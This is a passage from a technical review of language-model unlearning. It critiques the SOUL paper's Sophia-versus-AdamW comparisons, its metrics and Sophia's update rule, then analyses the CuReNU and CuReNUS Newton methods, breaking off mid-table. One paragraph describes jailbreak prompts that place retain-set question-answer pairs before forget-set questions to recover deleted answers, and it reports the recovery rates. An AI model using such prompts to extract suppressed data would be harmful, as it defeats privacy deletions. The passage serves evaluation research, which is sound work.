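| PO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 5 |
| NPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 1 |

Tuning each optimizer separately is a reasonable way to find out which does better in practice. However, λ is part of the loss, so the optimizers were minimizing different objectives in all three comparisons. The best setting also depends on how one weighs forgetting against retention when they conflict, and Jia and colleagues do not say how they weighed the two. They left AdamW's averaging constants at their usual values but describe Sophia's as the ones that worked best for unlearning, so Sophia may have received some extra tuning.

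The difference in λ does not explain why Sophia forgot more with GradDiff. Sophia's objective gave the retain set almost seven times as much weight as AdamW's did, which should have reduced forgetting. The higher λ could well explain Sophia's better scores on real authors and world facts, though. Separating the effect of the optimizer from that of λ would require running AdamW at λ = 2 with a learning rate high enough to match Sophia's forget accuracy.

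Unlearning with Sophia also produced at least as much forgetting as unlearning with AdamW, at an equal or lower learning rate. Curvature information may have made Sophia's steps more effective, or the steps may have been longer. As the pretraining section showed, a weight whose update is clipped moves by the full learning rate, which can be over four times as far as a typical AdamW step when gradients are noisy.

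### The five matched pairs

Jia and colleagues list settings for 13 comparisons. Five of these used the same learning rate, λ and number of epochs for both optimizers, and none of the five is on TOFU. The table gives BLEU after 300-token prompts for the Harry Potter task and the PKU-SafeRLHF toxicity score for detoxification. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text. Lower is better on all three measures.

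| Task, model and loss | Score before | AdamW | Sophia | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B, GradDiff | 3.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 11.18 | 10.66 |
| Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B, NPO | 3.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 10.17 | 9.37 |
| Harry Potter, OPT-1.3B, NPO | 6.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.12 | 19.79 |
| Detoxification, OPT-1.3B, PO | 0.1118 | 0.0253 | 0.0165 | 18.26 | 17.97 |
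| Detoxification, LLaMA2-7B, GradDiff | 0.1027 | 0.0989 | 0.0987 | 8.77 | 8.79 |

Sophia did better in most of these pairs, but its advantage was far smaller than with GradDiff on TOFU. On the first Harry Potter row, AdamW removed 82% of the overlap with the book and Sophia removed 88%. With NPO on LLaMA2-7B, AdamW removed 89% and Sophia 95%, although one of the four overlap scores, ROUGE-L after 100-token prompts, was slightly worse with Sophia. With NPO on OPT-1.3B, both optimizers removed nearly all of the overlap.

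In the last row, neither optimizer had much effect. Toxicity fell by less than 4% with both, and on a second set of prompts Sophia's model was slightly more toxic than the original (0.0722 against 0.0710). In the sample outputs Jia and colleagues print, the AdamW and Sophia models give the same insulting reply as the original. These results fit poorly with the claim that Sophia consistently outperforms AdamW. They also fit poorly with the simplest step-size explanation, because an optimizer that always took much longer steps should have changed this model more than AdamW did.

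On the Harry Potter task, Sophia's better forgetting and lower perplexity could come from faster progress rather than from its use of curvature. A longer step in the same direction would normally do more damage, but here the models had room to improve, because fine-tuning on the books had raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 8.79 to 10.73 and OPT-1.3B's from 16.49 to 59.33. Training on C4 during unlearning repairs some of this damage, so an optimizer that makes faster progress can score better on both measures. The NPO rows fit this explanation, because perplexity also fell with AdamW, though less than with Sophia.

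The first Harry Potter row and the PO row are harder to explain this way. With GradDiff on LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose above its starting point with AdamW and fell slightly below it with Sophia. With PO on OPT-1.3B, which had no earlier damage to repair, Sophia's model was less toxic and also lost slightly less of its ability to predict ordinary text. These two pairs are the best evidence in SOUL that Sophia finds a better trade-off rather than just moving further. But neither comparison has repeated runs or error bars, and equal learning rates do not mean the two optimizers take steps of equal size. PO also minimizes two ordinary prediction losses, so faster progress could lower both.

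### Scores that reward damage

Forget accuracy has a floor, so Jia and colleagues also report two other measures of forgetting on TOFU. Both have problems that favour a model whose answers have broken down.

SOUL and TOFU both report a metric called forget quality, but they define it differently. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and reports the p-value. SOUL compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those on the retain set and reports 1 − p, so a high score means that the model treats the two sets differently.

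A retrained model would also pass this version of the test. Maini and colleagues made the same comparison for a model that had never seen the forget set and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, which gives a score of 1.00. But a model that outputs nonsense on the forget set can also score 1.00, so a high score can reflect either successful forgetting or damage. GradDiff with Sophia scored 1.00, as did NPO with both optimizers.

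Lower scores are also hard to interpret, because when two distributions are identical, p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, and so does 1 − p. GradDiff with AdamW scored 0.02 and the original model scored 0.36, but this doesn't mean that the GradDiff model had forgotten less than the original. PO scored 0.72 with AdamW and 0.92 with Sophia, both below the 0.95 needed for a detectable difference at the usual 5% level.

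The other measure is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. The attack scores a text by the probability the model assigns to its least likely k% of tokens. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it trained on, so if even these tokens are fairly likely, the attacker guesses that the text was in the training set. The attack's AUC is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

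Jia and colleagues treat a lower attack AUC as better, however low it falls. The original model scored 0.7894 and GradDiff with Sophia scored 0.2156. But an attacker who knows that the forget-set texts now look unusually unlikely to the model can reverse the guess, which turns 0.2156 into 0.7844 and makes the attack almost as informative as it was before unlearning.

| Loss and optimizer | AUC | AUC with the better of the two guesses |
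|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| GradDiff, Sophia | 0.216 | 0.784 |
| PO, AdamW | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| PO, Sophia | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| NPO, AdamW | 0.306 | 0.694 |
| NPO, Sophia | 0.227 | 0.773 |

By this standard, AdamW with NPO hides the forget set best, and Sophia does worse than AdamW under either GradDiff or NPO. The PO scores hardly change because PO teaches the model to refuse without directly making the memorized answer less likely.

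An AUC of 0.5 isn't necessarily the right target, however. MUSE's privacy measure, PrivLeak, uses the retrained model as its reference. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) gives it as

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained,

so that zero is ideal. Jia and colleagues do not report a retrained model's AUC, and it might be well below 0.5. Their texts from outside the training set are questions about real authors and world facts, many of which LLaMA2 knows from pretraining. A retrained model would know who wrote *The Great Gatsby* but not when an invented author was born, so it would probably find the forget-set answers less likely. A low AUC could therefore be correct, and without the reference value we cannot say whether 0.2156 is too low.

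Comparing similar texts avoids much of this difficulty. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) applies the same kind of attack to training and test questions from one science dataset, where an AUC near 0.5 is a sensible goal. With k at 10, PO with Sophia scored 0.655, and the paper's own method scored 0.559.

### What the models wrote

The sample outputs show that low scores can come from gibberish. When Jia and colleagues asked for the title of an invented author's leadership book, the GradDiff model trained with AdamW still gave the right title. The one trained with Sophia answered with a long row of opening curly brackets, as it did for the other forget-set questions shown in the paper. It sometimes did this for questions about retained authors too. Asked about a writer from Baku, it began to repeat the question, then switched to brackets partway through the word "Azerbaijan".

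Models trained with NPO produced nonsense under both optimizers. The AdamW model repeated quotation marks or the word "Rom", and the Sophia model gave the same string of character codes each time. These outputs are private only in that they omit the fact, whereas a retrained model would give a fluent wrong answer or say that it didn't know.

Nonsense answers can also reveal that someone asked for the deletion. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and scored how abnormal the models' answers looked to an outsider. GradDiff made the model forget the data thoroughly but failed the paper's leakage test, because the model's answers on the forget set stood out from its other answers.

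PO is a better test of useful forgetting because it trains the model to give a sensible response. The PO model trained with Sophia replied that the leadership book was outside its area of expertise, while the one trained with AdamW gave the title. The Sophia model also answered the question about the writer from Baku, which the AdamW model refused. These examples favour Sophia, as does the overall drop from 37.00% to 28.75%, but the PO runs used different learning rates and values of λ.

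Jia and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten answers with jailbreak prompts, which put a question and answer from the retain set before the forget-set question to encourage the model to answer normally. With NPO, forget accuracy rose from 16% to 25% for AdamW's model, but only to 20% for Sophia's. With GradDiff, Sophia's model went from 10.25% to 16.00%, still no better than chance. The NPO result suggests that Sophia suppressed the answers somewhat more thoroughly than the tied scores imply. Jia and colleagues point out that the prompts were not optimized to break the model, so a stronger attack might recover more.

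### Explanations and later runs

Jia and colleagues explain Sophia's advantage with a plot of TOFU accuracy after each epoch. With GradDiff, Sophia's forget accuracy fell much faster than AdamW's, and its retain accuracy recovered after an early drop. They attribute the fast forgetting to the way SOUL accounts for the forget data's influence, and the recovery to the second-order optimizer's adaptive learning rate.

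Longer steps would produce the same fast forgetting. AdamW also adapts the learning rate of each weight, so adaptivity alone can't explain the recovery, and Sophia's higher λ is a simpler explanation. Plotting retain accuracy against forget accuracy, or against how far the weights had moved, instead of using epochs as the x-axis, would have given better evidence of whether Sophia's updates were better directed or just larger.

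Jia and colleagues list three limitations: they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, did not test robustness thoroughly, and did not study settings in which deletion requests keep arriving. They do not discuss the differences in λ and learning rate, or whether step size could explain their results.

Later experiments with GradDiff have mostly kept the mismatch in λ. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, used Sophia to update only the parts of the network that seemed to store the forget set. Their baseline scores for LLaMA2-7B on TOFU are the same as SOUL's, so they are not a replication. They also compared the optimizers on a smaller model, OLMo-1B, again with λ = 0.3 for the first-order method and λ = 2 for Sophia:

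| OLMo-1B on TOFU | Before unlearning | First-order GradDiff | GradDiff with Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 77.50% | 26.50% | 22.75% |
| Retain accuracy | 78.75% | 63.00% | 78.00% |
| World facts accuracy | 48.71% | 0.85% | 38.46% |

Here the two methods forgot nearly the same amount but differed greatly in retention. This would make sense if λ caused much of the difference, since λ controls how strongly the loss protects retained answers. Agarwal and colleagues found similar nonsense on a second benchmark, where OLMo-1B trained with Sophia answered forget-set questions by repeating the word "his".

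SOUL did less well in preliminary experiments on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. McKinney and colleagues found that, for the same reduction in biology accuracy, their replication of SOUL lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, significantly more than their other baselines did. They left it out of their main comparison. Those baselines used different forgetting losses, so the result is stronger evidence against SOUL as a complete method than against Sophia as an optimizer.

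## What Sophia computes under SOUL's published settings

SOUL counts as a second-order method because Sophia divides each weight's momentum by an estimate of the loss's curvature with respect to that weight. In an appendix on running time, Jia and colleagues explain that this estimate is the element-wise square of the gradient, recomputed at every step. Adam also keeps a running average of this quantity. Under the paper's settings, Sophia's average has almost no effect on the updates, because a constant meant to prevent division by zero is nearly always larger.

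The paper does not report gradient sizes or the share of clipped weights, so the figures below are derived from the published formula, not measured.

### The same two averages as Adam

As designed, Sophia-G squares gradients computed on answers sampled from the model, which requires an extra backward pass. SOUL's running times with AdamW and Sophia are nearly equal, which suggests that it skips this pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so repeating both at every step would nearly double the training time, and repeating only the backward pass would still add about two thirds. SOUL probably squares the gradient it has already computed for the unlearning loss, which uses the true labels rather than sampled answers.

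If so, both optimizers work from the same information. In their conference slides, Jia and colleagues note that each stores two numbers per weight. AdamW stores averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. SOUL stores averages of the gradient and the Hessian diagonal, which here is the squared gradient again. Leaving out weight decay and AdamW's corrections, the two rules are:

Adam: θ ← θ − η·m/√v

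Sophia: θ ← θ − η·clip(m/max(γh, ε), 1)

Adam's v and Sophia's h are both running averages of g², with v covering roughly the last 1,000 steps (β₂ = 0.999) and h roughly the last 20 (β₂ = 0.95). Sophia also drops the square root, puts a floor on the denominator, and caps the update. Because AdamW also uses squared gradients, any advantage Sophia has over it must come from these differences or from the other settings.

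Dropping the square root makes the step depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient and curvature ten times larger, so a Newton step stays the same. Adam's step also stays the same, because it divides by the square root of the squared gradient. Without the square root, the denominator h becomes a hundred times larger, so m/h shrinks to a tenth.

GradDiff adds a further problem. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget and retain examples. The gradient of the whole objective is −g_f + λg_r, and its square is

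g_f² − 2λg_f g_r + λ²g_r².

If g_f equals λg_r for some weight, the gradients of the objective's two terms cancel, so the square of their sum is zero. The optimizer then treats the objective as flat along that weight, even if the retain loss curves sharply there.

### A threshold that few weights can reach

SOUL sets γ to 0.04 and ε to 10⁻⁵, so Sophia divides the momentum by whichever is larger, 0.04h or 0.00001. The squared gradient enters the denominator only if

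h > 10⁻⁵ / 0.04 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴,

which corresponds to a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.016 for that single weight.

Very few weights in a large model can have gradients that big. If the norm of the whole gradient has a root-mean-square value of 10, the values of h add up to about 100, so at most 100/(2.5 × 10⁻⁴) = 400,000 weights can pass the threshold. That is 0.006% of the roughly 6.7 billion weights in LLaMA2-7B.

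Most of those 400,000 weights would still move by the full η regardless of their curvature, because their updates would hit the cap. If a weight's gradient is almost all batch noise, with root-mean-square size s, its momentum is typically about 0.23s and its h is about s². The weight moves less than η only if 0.23s is smaller than 0.04s², which requires s to exceed 5.7. With a gradient norm of 10, at most three weights in the model can have gradients of that size.

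For every weight below the threshold, the rule is

θ ← θ − η·clip(m/10⁻⁵, 1).

This is gradient descent with momentum and a cap on each weight's movement, and it contains no curvature estimate. In the GradDiff runs on TOFU, where η was 5 × 10⁻⁶, its learning rate is η/ε = 0.5.

The table shows how the result depends on gradient size. The last two columns assume the gradient is noise spread evenly over 6.7 billion weights.

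| Gradient norm | Most weights that can pass the threshold | Typical move, Sophia | Typical move, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.03η | 0.23η |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.28η | 0.23η |
| 10 | 400,000 | η | 0.23η |
| 100 | 40 million | η | 0.23η |

Adam divides by s, while Sophia divides by 10⁻⁵. Sophia therefore moves a weight further than Adam does when s is above 10⁻⁵, until the update reaches the cap, and less when s is below 10⁻⁵. Real gradients vary widely in size across weights, so a single model would contain weights of both kinds.

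SOUL trained with a batch size of 1, which tends to make gradients large and noisy. But some training software shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, which Liu and colleagues set to 1 in their pretraining runs. With the same limit and the published formula, the typical Sophia step would be only slightly longer than Adam's.

A memorized answer has a tiny gradient, so Sophia may start unlearning with shorter steps than Adam. Under gradient ascent, the gradient grows as the model forgets, and Sophia's steps lengthen with it up to the cap, while Adam mostly cancels this growth. The published rule would therefore take longer steps just as the forgetting loss begins to grow out of control.

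### How much further Sophia moves

Consider a weight whose gradient alternates between +10⁻³ and −10⁻³. Both optimizers use β₁ = 0.9, so the momentum settles into an alternation of its own, with size

0.1 × 10⁻³ / 1.9 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Adam divides the momentum, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, by √v = 10⁻³ and moves the weight by 0.053η. For Sophia, h is 10⁻⁶, so 0.04h is 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below ε = 10⁻⁵, and Sophia divides the momentum by ε instead. The result is 5.3, which the clip function reduces to 1, so the weight moves by η, about 19 times as far as with Adam at the same learning rate.

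These long steps cancel because the weight moves back and forth. A more realistic gradient has a small consistent part and a lot of noise. Suppose the consistent part is 10⁻⁴ and the noise has a standard deviation of 10⁻³ and is independent from step to step. Adam then drifts in the consistent direction by about 0.10η per step. Sophia moves by nearly the full η each step, in the right direction about two thirds of the time, so it drifts by about 0.34η per step. It makes 3.4 times as much progress as Adam while using no information that Adam lacks.

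If the gradient were the same at every step, both optimizers would move the weight by η. The advantage comes from gradient noise, which is high with a batch size of 1.

In the official Sophia repository, Liu and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb. They report that Adam behaves like Lion, which takes only sign steps, when Adam's learning rate is five times Lion's. They also say that Sophia's learning rate is directly comparable with Lion's. Their recommendation to start Sophia near AdamW's learning rate is for runs in which 10% to 50% of the weights stay below the cap. When nearly every weight hits the cap, Sophia is much closer to Lion.

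Applying both factors, 3.4 and 5, to SOUL's learning rates on TOFU gives these rough equivalents:

| Loss | Learning rate, AdamW | Learning rate, Sophia | AdamW rate with similar movement to Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

On this estimate, Sophia moved the weights 3.4 to 5 times as fast as AdamW with GradDiff, but only 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast with PO and NPO. The gap in forget accuracy between the optimizers was also far larger with GradDiff. This fits the step-size explanation, but the comparison covers only three losses. NPO also scored 16% with both optimizers, which is probably no better than chance and could hide a difference between them.

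### The official code gives different numbers

The settings in the SOUL paper do not quite match the software that Liu and colleagues released. Jia and colleagues say in one place that they used Sophia's default settings and in another that they used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The defaults in Liu and colleagues' code are 0.965 and 0.99. Only the value 0.04 agrees, and the code has no adjustable ε. It computes

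|m| / (0.04 × bs × h + 10⁻¹⁵)

and caps the result at 1. Here bs stands for the number of tokens in a batch, the factor B from the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator. Using ε = 10⁻⁵ would have required changing the code.

The code sets bs to 5,120 by default. LMFlow, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models, copied the optimizer with this default. An ordinary training loop calls the optimizer without arguments, so it would use 5,120 even for a batch of one short question and answer. The SOUL paper does not mention a batch-size factor, and Jia and colleagues' repository guide does not give one.

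With the default, the denominator is 204.8h plus a negligible constant, so the squared gradient now enters it for practically every weight. A typical noisy weight stays below the cap if 0.23s is smaller than 204.8s², which requires s to exceed about 0.0011. The table compares three versions of the rule at a gradient norm of 10.

| Denominator | Most weights with h in the denominator | Most weights that h typically keeps below the cap | Step when the gradient is very small |
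|---|---|---|---|
| max(0.04h, 10⁻⁵), as published | 400,000 | 3 | Shrinks with the gradient |
| 0.04h + 10⁻¹⁵, official code with bs = 1 | Nearly all | 3 | Full η |
| 204.8h + 10⁻¹⁵, official code with bs = 5,120 | Nearly all | 80 million | Full η |

Eighty million weights is about 1.2% of the model. In this version, curvature can affect some weights' updates, but at least 98.8% of the weights would typically still take sign steps.

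The official code also makes long steps more likely. With bs = 5,120, a weight moves at least as far as it would with Adam whenever s is below 1/204.8, or about 0.005. At a gradient norm of 10, at most 4.2 million weights (0.06%) can have an s above that threshold. In the alternating example, Sophia would move the weight by 0.26η instead of η, which is still five times as far as Adam would. Limiting the gradient norm to 1 would not remove this difference, because more weights reach the cap when gradients are smaller.

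So the claim that curvature has no influence on nearly all of the steps holds only with the published ε or a small batch-size factor. At a gradient norm of 10, all three versions of Sophia take longer steps than AdamW at the same learning rate. At lower norms, this conclusion is more secure for the official code.

### What happens to NPO's shrinking gradient

NPO slows down by multiplying each example's gradient by a weight W, which falls towards zero as the model forgets the answer. An optimizer that rescales gradients can undo some of this slowdown. If W falls slowly and by the same factor for every example, Adam's m and √v shrink together, so their ratio stays the same. Adam then keeps taking steps of the same length even though W has shrunk the gradients. Adam also has a constant in its denominator, but its usual value of 10⁻⁸ is too small to prevent this for most parameters.

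The cancellation takes time because v averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. A TOFU run in SOUL had 400 forget examples and five epochs, or 2,000 steps at a batch size of 1. Suppose W stays at 1 for the first 200 steps and then drops to 0.013, the value from the earlier NPO example. Once the momentum has adjusted, Adam's steps are about 1.4% of their former length. They grow again as the large early gradients fade from v, reaching about 7% at step 2,000, which offsets a factor of about five of the 77-fold drop in W.

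Two other things preserve NPO's effect under Adam. First, all examples share one denominator for each weight, so an answer the model has already forgotten still counts for less than one it remembers. Second, the retain loss contributes to v. When W is small, the retain gradient makes up most of v and keeps the denominator from shrinking, so the forget examples lose influence as intended. The AdamW runs of NPO on TOFU used λ = 5, which makes this protection fairly strong.

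Sophia's published floor does not shrink with the gradient, so it preserves NPO's slowdown for any weight whose momentum is below 10⁻⁵. Above that, the cap keeps the step at η until the momentum falls below the floor. A weight with a momentum of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, typical for a gradient norm of 10, moves by the full η. After W falls to 0.013, its momentum is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and it moves by 0.04η. But a weight that started with a momentum of 10⁻² still moves by η, because its momentum has only fallen to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the floor.

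The official code would instead take larger steps when gradients shrink. If all of a weight's gradients shrink to a tenth of their size, m shrinks to a tenth but h shrinks to a hundredth, so m/h becomes ten times larger. A weight that was moving by 0.1η would then move by η. With β₂ = 0.95, h adjusts within a few dozen steps, so this version of Sophia could speed up unlearning where NPO is designed to slow it. The retain loss would again limit the effect.

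### The case for squared gradients as curvature

The earlier yes-or-no example showed that the squared gradient for one answer can be 99 times too small or too large as an estimate of curvature. Squared gradients may be better at ranking the weights than at estimating the scale of the curvature.

Let J_i be the derivative of the model's single output with respect to weight i. If the true answer has probability p, the squared gradient for that weight is J_i²(1 − p)², and the Gauss-Newton curvature is J_i²p(1 − p). The squared gradient is therefore (1 − p)/p times the curvature. This factor is the same for every weight, so for one example, squared gradients give the right ratio of curvature between any two weights. Errors in the ratio appear when the optimizer averages over examples, because examples whose true answer has a low probability count too much. They also appear when the model has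 many outputs, as a language model does.

The scale is also right if the model's probabilities match the data, because the true answers then behave like answers sampled from the model, for which the average squared gradient equals the curvature. Kunstner and colleagues warn against the empirical Fisher in general, but they accept that it approaches the true Fisher when the model fits the data distribution and there is enough data. SOUL's retain set for the Harry Potter and detoxification tasks was ordinary web text, on which a pretrained model's probabilities should be roughly right. The argument is weaker on TOFU, where the model has memorized both the forget set and the retain set.

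Adam also benefits from any such information, but Sophia without the square root would use it more strongly. If one weight has ten times the gradient of another and a hundred times the curvature, Adam moves both by about the same amount. An unclipped Sophia step moves the weight with higher curvature a tenth as far as the other, as Newton's method would.

This could matter even if only 1% of the weights stay below the cap, because those weights would have the largest gradients. With the official code and bs = 5,120, a noisy weight with s = 0.01 typically moves by 0.11η, compared with 0.23η under Adam, while most other weights move by the full η. Sophia would then move most of the model further than Adam does, but move the most sensitive weights less. Raising AdamW's learning rate could not reproduce that pattern. Under the published ε, almost no weight gets this smaller step.

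SOUL's tuning gives this view some indirect support. Jia and colleagues chose a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for AdamW with PO and NPO, so their search covered that value for at least those losses. If they also tried it with GradDiff, they preferred the run at 5 × 10⁻⁶, which forgot very little, perhaps because longer AdamW steps did too much damage. In that case, Sophia tolerated steps that were too long for AdamW. However, they do not report the rejected runs, and the AdamW setting they chose had a retain weight of 0.3, compared with 2 for Sophia. Longer steps are more likely to damage retained answers when the loss gives those answers so little weight.

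## Repeated Newton steps with automatic damping: CuReNU and CuReNUS

Sophia, as Jia and colleagues ran it for SOUL, probably made little use of curvature. Bui and colleagues instead work with the Hessian itself. CuReNU (Cubic-Regularized Newton Unlearning) takes damped Newton steps and sets the damping from the length of each step, so nobody has to choose it by hand. CuReNUS is a stochastic version that is computationally practical for a language model. In *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found theoretically that models with many parameters relative to their data need at least two Newton steps, and more as the forget set grows.

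### Forgetting by minimizing the retain loss

Both methods minimize the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Let g_f and g_r be the average gradients of that loss on the forget and retain sets, which have n_f and n_r examples. At a minimum of the full training loss the two contributions cancel:

n_f g_f + n_r g_r = 0, so g_r = −(n_f/n_r) g_f.

With H_r for the Hessian of the retain loss, the first Newton step is therefore

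−H_r⁻¹ g_r = (n_f/n_r) H_r⁻¹ g_f.

This is an uphill step on the forget set, and it has the same form as the influence update.

The push is weak, however. In each TOFU round, Bui and colleagues remove 80 of 4,000 examples, so the factor n_f/n_r is about 1/49. A model that has memorized every answer also has a tiny g_f, so the original weights are already close to a minimum of the retain loss, which has no term that rewards forgetting itself.

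The paper concedes part of this in an appendix, which says that a low retain loss is necessary for matching the retrained model but sufficient only in special cases, such as strongly convex losses. The appendix adds that a small negated gradient on the forget set helps keep the model from getting stuck at the original solution. Including this term would turn the objective into a mild form of GradDiff. The printed algorithms sample only the retain set, and the paper does not say whether any reported runs included the extra term.

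### Why plain Newton steps explode

Any Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions u_i along which the curvature acts independently. The curvature along each one is an eigenvalue, λ_i. A Newton step δ with damping γ has squared length

‖δ‖² = Σ (u_iᵀg)² / (λ_i + γ)².

Take two directions with eigenvalues 10 and 0.0001, and a gradient of 1 along the sharp direction and 0.01 along the flat one:

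| Damping γ | Move along the sharp direction | Move along the flat direction | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

Without damping, nearly all of the movement is along the flat direction, which holds only 1% of the gradient. Damping of γ = 0.001 makes the step eleven times shorter, but it is still far too long. With γ = 1, movement along the flat direction matches gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, while movement along the sharp direction is an eleventh of what gradient descent would give, so curvature still affects the step. With γ = 1,000, the step is almost pure gradient descent.

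Real networks have far more flat directions than this. Ten thousand copies of the flat direction would make the γ = 0.001 step a hundred times longer, about 909.

Negative eigenvalues make a small γ even riskier. If the flat direction had an eigenvalue of −0.00099, adding 0.001 would leave 0.00001, and the step would have length 1,000. The pseudo-inverse, another common fix, skips directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero but still divides by tiny nonzero eigenvalues.

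### Letting the step length set the damping

Cubic regularization, which Bui and colleagues take from work by Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak in 2006, starts from an assumption about how fast the curvature itself can change. Suppose that moving the weights a distance s changes the curvature by at most Ms. (The paper calls this constant L, which here already stands for the loss.) In one dimension, with slope g and curvature h at the starting point, the curvature after a move of s is at most h + Ms. Integrating once bounds the slope by g + hs + ½Ms². Integrating again bounds the loss, and the same argument in many dimensions gives

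L(θ + δ) ≤ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + (M/6)‖δ‖³.

Unlike Newton's quadratic model, this bound holds everywhere, so a step that lowers it below L(θ) must also lower the true loss. Setting the gradient of the right-hand side to zero gives

g + Hδ + (M/2)‖δ‖δ = 0, so δ = −(H + γI)⁻¹g with γ = (M/2)‖δ‖.

This is a damped Newton step whose damping grows with the length of the step. The equation has δ on both sides, so CuReNU solves it by search. It tries a length r, computes the step with damping Mr/2, and adjusts r until the step has length r. The search starts with damping just large enough to make every eigenvalue positive.

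In the two-direction example, M = 5 gives γ = 0.26 and a step of length 0.105, which moves 0.097 along the sharp direction and 0.038 along the flat one. M = 400 gives γ = 10 and a step of length 0.050, which moves only 0.001 along the flat direction.

If all the curvature is negligible, the step length is

‖δ‖ = √(2‖g‖/M).

M therefore acts much like a learning rate, and the user has to choose it. Bui and colleagues used 5 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 50 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 80 for AG-News (news items sorted by topic) and 400 for TOFU. Going from 5 to 400 shrinks the step in flat directions about ninefold for the same gradient. They suggest guessing M and raising it if the model fails to converge. They report that results on FashionMNIST vary little with M, but also that CuReNU needs an M of roughly 70 there to keep the bound valid, whereas their main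 FashionMNIST test used 5.

CuReNU has better convergence guarantees than gradient descent. To reach a point where the slope is below ε, it needs on the order of ε^−1.5 steps, while gradient descent needs ε^−2. For ε = 0.01, that means about 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The point CuReNU reaches also has no strongly negative curvature. But these guarantees are about the retain loss and hold for long runs, whereas CuReNU took only one step in the main test.

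### The stochastic version

CuReNU has to store and factor the full Hessian. For the FashionMNIST network, which has just 20,728 weights, that is already 430 million entries. CuReNUS needs only Hessian-vector products, like Hutchinson's estimator in Sophia. Each outer step works as follows:

1. Draw two separate batches from the retain set, one for the gradient and one for the curvature. On TOFU they contain 10 and 5 examples.
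2. Add a random vector of length σ = 0.1 to the gradient, giving g̃.
3. Starting from δ = 0, take five gradient-descent steps on the cubic bound. Each one needs a new Hessian-vector product.
4. Add δ to the weights.

TOFU runs used ten outer steps and FashionMNIST runs used twenty. The random vector is needed when the gradient has no component along a direction of negative curvature, because without a small push the inner loop could never start moving in that direction. The amount of noise seems not to matter much, since accuracy on FashionMNIST was similar for σ between 0.001 and 10 and collapsed only at 100.

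Differentiating the cubic bound gives the inner update

δ ← δ − η[g̃ + Hδ + (M/2)‖δ‖δ].

The paper prints two other versions. The equation in the main text leaves out the cubic term, and the pseudocode in the appendix includes it with M in place of M/2. The M probably comes from an earlier draft. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the cubic term as (M/3)‖δ‖³, whose gradient has the coefficient M. The factor of two matters little when M is chosen by hand, but leaving the term out would remove the automatic damping from the inner loop.

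The pseudocode also contains a shortcut for large gradients. When ‖g‖ is at least ρ²/M, where ρ is an upper limit on the curvature, it skips the inner loop and moves straight down the gradient by

R = −c/M + √((c/M)² + 2‖g‖/M).

Here c is the curvature along the gradient, so the Hessian affects only the length of the step. The paper gives no value for ρ, so it is impossible to tell how often the shortcut applied.

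### How much curvature five inner steps can use

The inner loop approaches a Newton step only if it runs long enough. Leaving out the cubic term, k inner steps move the weights along a direction with curvature λ by

[1 − (1 − ηλ)^k] / λ

per unit of gradient. The TOFU runs used k = 5 and set η to the training learning rate, 0.001:

| Curvature λ | Full Newton step | Five inner steps | Gradient descent, rate 0.005 |
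|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |

Stopping after five steps acts as heavy damping, equivalent to a γ of about 200 in flat directions. Unless the curvature is in the hundreds, the result is nearly the same as one gradient-descent step at five times the learning rate. The cubic term hardly changes this. For a gradient of length 1 and M = 400, it shortens the step by less than 1%, which would explain why CuReNUS is so insensitive to M.

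With the published settings, both branches of CuReNUS mostly follow the gradient. CuReNU, which solves the cubic problem properly, uses the Hessian much more.

### The image-model test

The full Hessian is affordable only for a tiny network, so Bui and colleagues compared the Newton variants on FashionMNIST. In one test they removed all the images of one class:

| Method | Update length | Accuracy, removed class | Accuracy, retained images |
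|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | – | 0.00% | 91.21% |
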